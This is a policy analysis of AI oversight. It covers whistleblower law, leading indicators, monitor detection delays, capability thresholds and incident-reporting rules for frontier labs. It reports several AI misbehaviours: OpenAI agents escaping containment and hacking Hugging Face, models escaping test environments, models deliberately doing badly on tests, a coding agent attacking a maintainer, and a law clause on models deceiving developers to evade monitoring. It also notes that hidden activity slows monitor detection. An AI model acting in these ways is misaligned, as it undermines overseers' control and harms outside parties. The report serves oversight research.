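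The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and also found that insiders mattered. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing it. Investors, auditors and the stock market regulator did not expose most of it, although their jobs were closest to that task. Money helped to explain why employees came forward, but rewards would be harder to arrange for warnings about AI. American law can pay a whistleblower a share of the money that the government recovers from a fraud. When a warning prevents a catastrophe, there is no money to recover, so a government would have to fund the reward itself.

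### Protecting people who warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to a December 2025 report in the San Francisco Public Press, one signatory, William Saunders, later told a Senate committee that staff leaving OpenAI stood to lose their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped that practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it.

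Employees who speak up can still lose a lot. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. A whistleblower might have to go to court to recover that equity, worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Foreign employees may lose their visas along with their jobs. Some laws also do not clearly protect warnings that people give as part of their ordinary work, which is a problem for safety researchers because labs employ them to give warnings.

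California tried to close some of these gaps in September 2025 with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, including a lab's failure to report a serious incident. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents have clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial, and it must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

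The danger must also take one of a few listed forms, which include loss of control and expert help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight, so an employee who feared that a criminal would direct the model to attack a power grid might not be protected. Theft of model weights is not listed, so a security engineer worried about weak defences would have to argue that a stolen model would cause one of the listed harms, or show that the lab was breaking its own published safety framework.

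*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with requiring a secure internal reporting channel and notices that tell staff their rights. The lab must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its directors. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's strictest duties, takes in that much every ten minutes or so. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter a lab more. Staff may take their concerns to the state attorney general, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The California Legislature also exempted these reports from public-records requests, which protects whistleblowers but makes it harder for outsiders to press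 for action.

Earlier drafts protected more people. One California Assembly analysis describes a bill that covered contractors as well as employees. An analysis of a later version says legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in the first week of September 2025 cut whistleblower protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that wider protection would invite unfair use and put trade secrets at risk.

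The model by Beim and colleagues gives Gandhi's argument some support, since each alarm is less informative when people raise it too readily. But legislators could protect trade secrets by limiting who receives reports, without limiting who may make them. Leaving out contractors and outside evaluators excludes some of the people who test models for the dangers the law addresses.

SB 53 protects staff in certain jobs who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it lists the law as giving no protection before harm, and its own article mentions this exception. Its criticism is fair for smaller dangers, where an employee may not be protected until somebody breaks a law.

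New York's general whistleblower law has a simpler test. It covers contractors and protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and danger to a single person can be enough. Ganz and Koch recommend that standard for AI laws, though in July 2026 they could point to only a few states that used it. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply a similar standard nationally and also cover dangers to national security. Meanwhile, President Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to sue to overturn state regulation of AI.

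The European Union's AI Office runs a reporting tool for people who work on AI, which it opened before legal protection for its users took effect. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of that law, but not every danger. It gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond in substance. An emergency at a lab could be over within a week, so urgent warnings need a separate line that someone with authority answers at any hour.

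Aviation offers a model for collecting warnings that people would otherwise hide because reporting them means admitting a mistake. Since 1976, NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report errors and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

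A reporting system like NASA's would suit near misses at AI labs, such as an engineer leaving a server exposed for an afternoon. It would be less suitable for emergencies, because once NASA has removed a name, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve at a lab. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but perhaps six people know about a particular test, and their manager could guess which of them filed the report.

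| Protection | Who can use it | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All employees for breaches of the law, some safety staff for dangers | Yes, for those staff, if the danger is catastrophic and of a listed kind |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU law |
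| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Yes, it would |
| US aviation's confidential reporting | Anyone involved in flying | Yes |

Staff at a joint lab might have none of these protections. California's rules apply only to employees whose contracts fall under Californian law, and international organisations are usually immune from staff claims in national courts. The member governments would therefore have to write protection into the lab's founding agreement. It should protect evaluators and contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of dangers as well as breaches of rules. It should also prohibit governments from recalling or punishing a seconded engineer for raising an alarm.

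## Choosing indicators that move before the harm does

Legal protection makes it safer to report a warning sign, but staff and overseers still need to know which signs to watch. A leading indicator is a measurable sign that tends to change before the harm occurs, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. When harm is irreversible, overseers need leading indicators, but the figures that are easiest for organisations to collect are usually lagging ones.

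### Leading and lagging indicators in process safety

Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at places such as refineries and chemical plants. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised BP for having judged process safety at its American refineries mainly by workers' injury rates. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, so they can improve for years even if nobody inspects the pressure valves.

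The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts larger releases of dangerous material, and Tier 2 counts smaller ones. Tier 3 counts the times a safety system had to activate, such as when a relief valve opened. Tier 4 tracks the routine work that prevents releases, such as finishing inspections on time. Tier 4 indicators move earliest, but they are also the weakest evidence that an accident is coming, because most late inspections don't lead to one.

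Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which harm the overseer is worried about. A small leak comes after the corrosion that caused it but before the explosion it might cause.

### Five tests for an indicator

The first test is how early the indicator moves. An indicator that moves three days before the harm is useless to an overseer that needs a week to respond. Collection time also matters, because a figure a lab compiles quarterly may be three months old when the overseer sees it.

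An indicator should also catch a large share of real cases. That share is hard to measure for catastrophes because few or none have happened, so an overseer has to rely on near misses and staged exercises.

An indicator's false positive rate matters more as the harm gets rarer. Suppose serious trouble is developing in one week out of 1,000, and an indicator moves in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of ordinary ones. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms real.

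The overseer must be able to observe the indicator, preferably through raw data rather than the lab's summary. The indicator should also be hard to game, ideally as hard to fake as the underlying problem is to fix. A lab can train a model on questions like those in a test or choose a flattering baseline, and a model may deliberately do badly on the test.

| Indicator | How early it moves | How often it catches real cases | How often it misfires | Can the overseer observe it? | Can the lab or the model game it? |
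|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue safety repairs | Often months ahead | Only where neglect is the cause | Often | Yes, with access to the repair log | The lab can mark repairs as done |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Months ahead, if the warning level is low enough | Only for abilities that someone thought to test | Whenever an able model turns out to be harmless | Only if the lab shares results for unreleased models | Both can |
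| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Possibly earliest of all | Unknown | Probably often | Only if the lab shares the survey | Staff may know which answer suits the lab |
| Press reports of incidents | After some harm, perhaps before worse | Misses most minor events | When publicity rises but danger does not | Yes | A lab can keep incidents quiet |

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

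Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for a regulator to learn much by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore scores less serious events by the probability that each would have led to core damage, a method called accident-precursor analysis. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

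The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events, and a national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. An analyst can often dismiss others with a rough calculation. For the rest, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what failed and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

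If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order, the score is how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. When both apply, the NRC uses the higher figure.

An event with a score of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, normally counts as a precursor. The NRC calls an event important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³, and it reports significant events to Congress. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio scored 6 × 10⁻³, or about one chance in 170. Cracked nozzles had leaked and the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated. The analysts also accounted for the possibility that debris might have clogged an emergency sump and that pumps might have failed. Nobody was hurt, so an overseer relying on complaints from victims would not have received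 any.

The method can also reveal dangerous combinations of faults. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other generator was out for maintenance. Either fault alone might be minor, but together they left the plant without a working emergency generator for those five days. An AI lab could have a similar gap if it took a network monitor offline in the same week that someone leaked a password.

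The scores show that a simple count of precursors can be misleading. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, and each of these carried, on average, nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

They also show the limits of relying on operators' reports. One of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding about a fault the operator had not reported. Eight of the ten each involved equipment that was out of order for at least 92 days, so a safeguard can be missing for months even in a heavily regulated industry.

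The NRC takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that its oversight works, but this is weak evidence because ten annual counts can reveal only large changes. For example, generator failures caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, yet the ten-year test showed no significant trend.

### What an AI version would lack

Nobody has a model of how an AI system would escape control that is comparable to engineers' understanding of a reactor meltdown, where they know in some detail which safeguards have to fail and in what order. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change, and note that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier systems.

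There are also too few recorded events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC's programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 exceeded the one-in-a-million threshold. For AI, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

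Without a model of how accidents happen, a lab would have to estimate the danger of a near miss by counting how many such events ended in catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would end that way, it would need to observe about 3,000 of them without a catastrophe. The lab would probably replace its AI model before collecting that many, and the old record might not apply to the new model.

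A lab could still use a cruder method, recording after each near miss which safeguards failed and how many remained. If two remained, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of disaster was about one in 100. But safeguards often fail for the same reason. If the second fails half the time when the first does, the chance rises to one in 20. These figures are too rough to compare with the NRC's thresholds, but they could help the lab decide which near misses to investigate first.

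### How quickly a monitor can detect a change

Most indicators fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. A monitor that reacts to every fluctuation will raise many false alarms, while one that waits for stronger evidence will respond later. Statisticians call the problem of balancing the two quickest-change detection. Gary Lorden, a mathematician, showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

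delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average time between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and D is the information, in nats, that each observation carries about whether a change has occurred. A typical day's data raise the odds that something has changed by about 11% at 0.1 nats a day, and multiply them by about 2.7 at 1 nat a day.

If an overseer will accept one false alarm every 1,000 days, ln(γ) is about 6.9. An indicator that supplies 0.1 nats a day then takes about 69 days to reveal a change, and one that supplies 1 nat a day takes about seven. That delay is part of the response time, and checking and reporting start only after it.

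A method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 helps explain the formula. The monitor keeps a running score, adding each day the logarithm of how much more likely that day's data would be if something had changed than if nothing had. If the score turns negative, the monitor resets it to zero. In normal times the score stays near zero. After a change it climbs by D a day on average, and the monitor sounds the alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of 6.9 keeps false alarms at least 1,000 days apart on average.

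Tolerating more false alarms helps less than we might expect. Accepting one every 100 days instead of every 1,000 shortens the delay from 69 days to 46. Doubling the information to 0.2 nats a day shortens it from 69 days to 35, with no extra false alarms. A second indicator can supply that extra information if its errors are independent of the first one's.

Running many separate monitors also multiplies false alarms. If a lab runs 100 monitors and each raises a false alarm every 1,000 days, staff will face one every ten days. To restore the overall rate to one every 1,000 days, the lab would have to limit each monitor to one false alarm every 100,000 days, which raises the detection delay at 0.1 nats a day to about 115 days. Sidhu and colleagues similarly warn that balancing sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts may get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow.

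A real monitor will usually do worse than the formula. Lorden's result assumes that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that designers know what the data look like before and after it. But nobody has good data on an AI system that is escaping control. An intruder or a model that hides its activity also reduces D. If D fell to 0.01 nats a day, the delay would be about 690 days, and many attacks would be over by then.

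### Capability thresholds and lead time

The abilities of AI models tend to grow from one model to the next, so an overseer can try to act before they become dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab or government has decided in advance to require stronger precautions. If it sits some distance below the dangerous level, the gap is a safety margin, and

lead time = margin / rate of progress

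If models gain 12 points a year on an index of ability, a margin of six points gives six months to prepare. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the same margin gives three months.

Testing and decisions use up part of this time. If a lab tests its models every three months, they could cross the threshold the day after a test, and the lab might not find out until the next one. If agreeing on a response then takes a month, a six-month lead leaves at least two months to carry it out. With a three-month lead, the models could reach the dangerous level a month before the lab decides what to do.

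The lead is even shorter if progress speeds up after the models cross the threshold. In the example, if the rate doubled three months into the six-month lead, the remaining three points would take only six weeks. An overseer can compensate by lowering the threshold, but this will also catch more models that turn out to be harmless, and labs will object to the expense.

An indicator's measurement error can be larger than the safety margin. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes about half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the benchmark, which had few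 very long tasks. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and the top of the interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, so the uncertainty covered about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

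Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Across that range, a margin that used to give a six-month lead would now give between two and about four and a half months, with a central estimate of three. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress may have been slower on tasks without them.

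METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and overseers might share the concern. But governments and other outsiders who rely on the published version can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

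Released models also gave a weaker signal than unreleased ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public record was consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but data on unreleased models ruled this out. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An overseer who relied on that forecast would have expected a six-month lead to shrink to about five months, not three.

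Public data can reveal some changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trend lines to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each line predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A lab cannot redact such measures, though it can still delay releasing a model.

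Anthropic's threshold shows how much can depend on wording. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

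In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

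An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the true figure is above two. A rule that depends on the central estimate therefore invites arguments over small differences in it. The rule could instead take effect when the upper end of the interval reaches two. That would trigger it earlier and give the lab a reason to measure more precisely, since a narrower interval would postpone the trigger if progress really was slower. The overseer would have to fix the method of calculation in advance, or the lab could choose whichever analysis gave the lowest figure.

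Some measures inside a lab should change before overall progress speeds up. Cotra reasons that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra guesses that the required increase is now nearer tenfold, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

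If this reasoning is right, researchers' productivity would double well before overall progress did, which makes it an attractive leading indicator. But it is hard to measure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. An overseer could instead time researchers on similar tasks with and without AI, though that would take more work than a survey and would interrupt the researchers.

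### Reading trends in incident data

Incidents are a lagging indicator of the harm they involve, but a rise in small ones may warn of something worse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the number of reports can rise: the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or people may be reporting a larger share of incidents.

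Distinguishing a change in the incident rate from a change in use requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much the systems are used. If incidents rise from 20 to 40 a year while use grows from one million hours to four million, the count has doubled but the rate has halved, from 20 per million hours to 10. If the count stays at 20 while use falls by half, the rate has doubled, but anyone watching only the count would miss it.

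Abraham and colleagues correct incident counts for late reports, divide by exposure, and then adjust for media attention. They use the results to place each type of incident in one of six phases. The first two are no evidenced occurrence and rare occurrence. The third is rapid expansion, when incidents grow faster than use. A harm may then become endemic, first without effective controls and later with them, and finally become rare again. The labels come from epidemiology, where officials also have to act on incomplete counts. Because the first phase means only that nobody has observed an incident, this method would give no warning of a danger whose first occurrence is a catastrophe.

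Self-driving cars made a good test because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive. The researchers examined 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in a public database that relies on media reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of months had no incidents. Delays that long make the latest few months look safer than they were. The researchers compared the media-based series with the official collision reports and concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the phase. They recommend that a panel of experts decide, using the models as evidence.

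Exposure is harder to measure elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos) from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, giving less weight to older bookmarks. This is a reasonable makeshift measure, but people can bookmark a program without using it, and one user may produce thousands of fakes.

A frontier lab has much better data on exposure than any outsider, including how many requests its models handle and how many hours they work on their own. An overseer that receives incident reports should also ask for these figures, broken down by model and type of task. In a single total, the growth of an older, safer product could hide a rising danger in a new one.

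Changes in monitoring can also create false trends. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a lab installed a monitor that caught all of those, its automated count would rise by about 62% even if the danger stayed the same. Running the old and new monitors side by side for a few months would show how much of the rise came from better detection.

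## Writing reporting rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Overseers can act on a leading indicator only if they see it. Reporting rules address this by setting triggers, which are conditions under which someone must report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such rules for frontier AI, but most of their triggers apply only after somebody is hurt. By then, it may be too late to recover a stolen model or contain an engineered pathogen.

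### The American state laws

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the Illinois law's duties begin in 2028, according to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law's own section on incident reports gives no later date, so that duty probably starts in January 2027.

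The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. How much the laws reveal depends on what a lab has to report. The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
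- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a lab loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this list almost word for word. All three laws use the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's whistleblower rules, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

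Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. Suppose a lab finds in March that someone has copied its best model, and in September a criminal uses the copy to hurt people. The theft does not become reportable until September, and even then the lab will report it only if it learns of the injuries and connects them to its model.

All three laws also require labs to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not count as a critical safety incident, so this duty does not cover it, even if the thief is dangerous.

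For other critical incidents, California allows 15 days from discovery, the same total time that the 7-1-7 target gives health authorities. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours. That period starts when the lab determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The lab therefore cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

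The laws in all three states cover unreleased models because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations). The reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Large labs must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a lab set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

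The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a lab thinks an unreported incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, its expected fine in California is at most $200,000. Both states' fines apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier lab must report incidents but does not face these fines.

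New York had a rule with an earlier trigger but repealed and replaced it. Under the 2025 version, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, a lab had 72 hours to disclose an incident that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reports that labs also had to report the theft of a model, and that fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that it brought some key definitions into line with California's. Labs benefit from having one definition to follow, but New York's now has the same weakness as California's.

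A future federal rule could also change who receives the reports. All three states would let a lab comply with an approved federal rule instead of their own. New York would still require the lab to send the state a copy of each report. California has no such requirement, so its emergency office might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed the report on.

A joint lab owned by several governments might not have to report to any of these states. New York and Illinois define a developer as a "person", and their lists of what counts as a person end with "any other nongovernmental organization". The lab could argue that it is governmental and therefore not a "person". The member governments would need to put a reporting duty in the lab's founding agreement.

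### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four outcomes involve harm that has already happened, though breaches of fundamental rights law are a partial exception.

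The Act's Code of Practice, which labs can voluntarily sign to help show they comply, adds deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes copying model weights out of the lab, even if the model itself does the copying. They must also send updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report afterwards. Under the American laws, a lab may amend its first report but does not have to.

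That five-day deadline comes closest of any of these rules to requiring labs to report a theft before it causes harm. Its legal force is uncertain because the Code relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, and a lab could argue that a theft counts only once it has led to one of the four outcomes. The European rules are also less clear than the American state laws about whether a lab must report incidents involving a model it uses only internally, since many of the Act's duties apply only when a model is on the EU market.

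| Rule | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Must a lab report weight theft before anyone is hurt? | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | No | Yes |
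| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Arguably, within five days | Unclear if use is only internal |

### California's ruling on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

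As the law is worded, an AI system can break out of a lab's control and into another firm's computers without creating a duty to report. The clauses on theft and loss of control require an injury, and hacking a software company does not normally injure anyone. The damage would have to be enormous to count as a catastrophe. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, so an attack on another company does not by itself meet it.

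Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have given labs 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of model weights and a model acting without a user's request. This rule would probably have covered the breach, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had risen. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, mainly because he objected to how it chose which models to regulate.

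Newsom's government now wants more reports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a state report of 18 November that recommends expanding incident reporting and adding new shutdown powers. It mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, but it does not list the events that would newly require a report. If the state still requires reports only after death or injury, and just makes them longer, the rules will not cover most of those incidents.

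Eight days earlier, *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and other colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, had also urged California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. If that is its purpose, the high threshold is especially ill-suited to it, because the law does not collect information about near misses, which would supply much of the evidence.

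### Ten incidents, eight criteria

To test what different triggers would catch, Gomez and colleagues wrote a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten documented cases. The procedure sorts each case into one of three categories: "escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

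The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the copying of weights out of a lab, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
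4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require action in more than one country?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

| Incident | What happened | Result |
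|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage | Hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, without the subjects' consent | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers reached 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
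| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Agent attacks a person | A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a suspected attack, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
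| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaign | Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles made with AI | Escalate |
| Data poisoning | A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents. The assessors also caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm, but only because criterion 4 let them add up many small harms. The EU and California rules have no such step, and California's SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident".

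Several existing reporting triggers require confirmation of harm that the lab cannot provide. A lab can see someone copy its weights or ask for help with a weapon, but it cannot see the harm that follows. Gomez and colleagues recommend early triggers when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Weight theft seems to meet all three, at least when the thief is capable and hostile.

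They find only one trigger in current law that does not depend on confirmed harm, SB 53's deception clause. The European Code's clause on stolen weights may be another. They also quote a version of California's theft clause that includes property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower part of SB 53. The reporting rule counts only death or bodily injury.

A reporting rule whose first test is whether AI caused the harm will miss cases where the lab could have helped to prevent it. Two of the three discarded cases show the problem. The ricin plot failed the first criterion because nobody knew whether AI had played a part, yet an overseer would want to hear of a possible weapons plot before that was known. In the school shooting, AI did not cause the attack, but the lab allegedly had a warning and did not share it.

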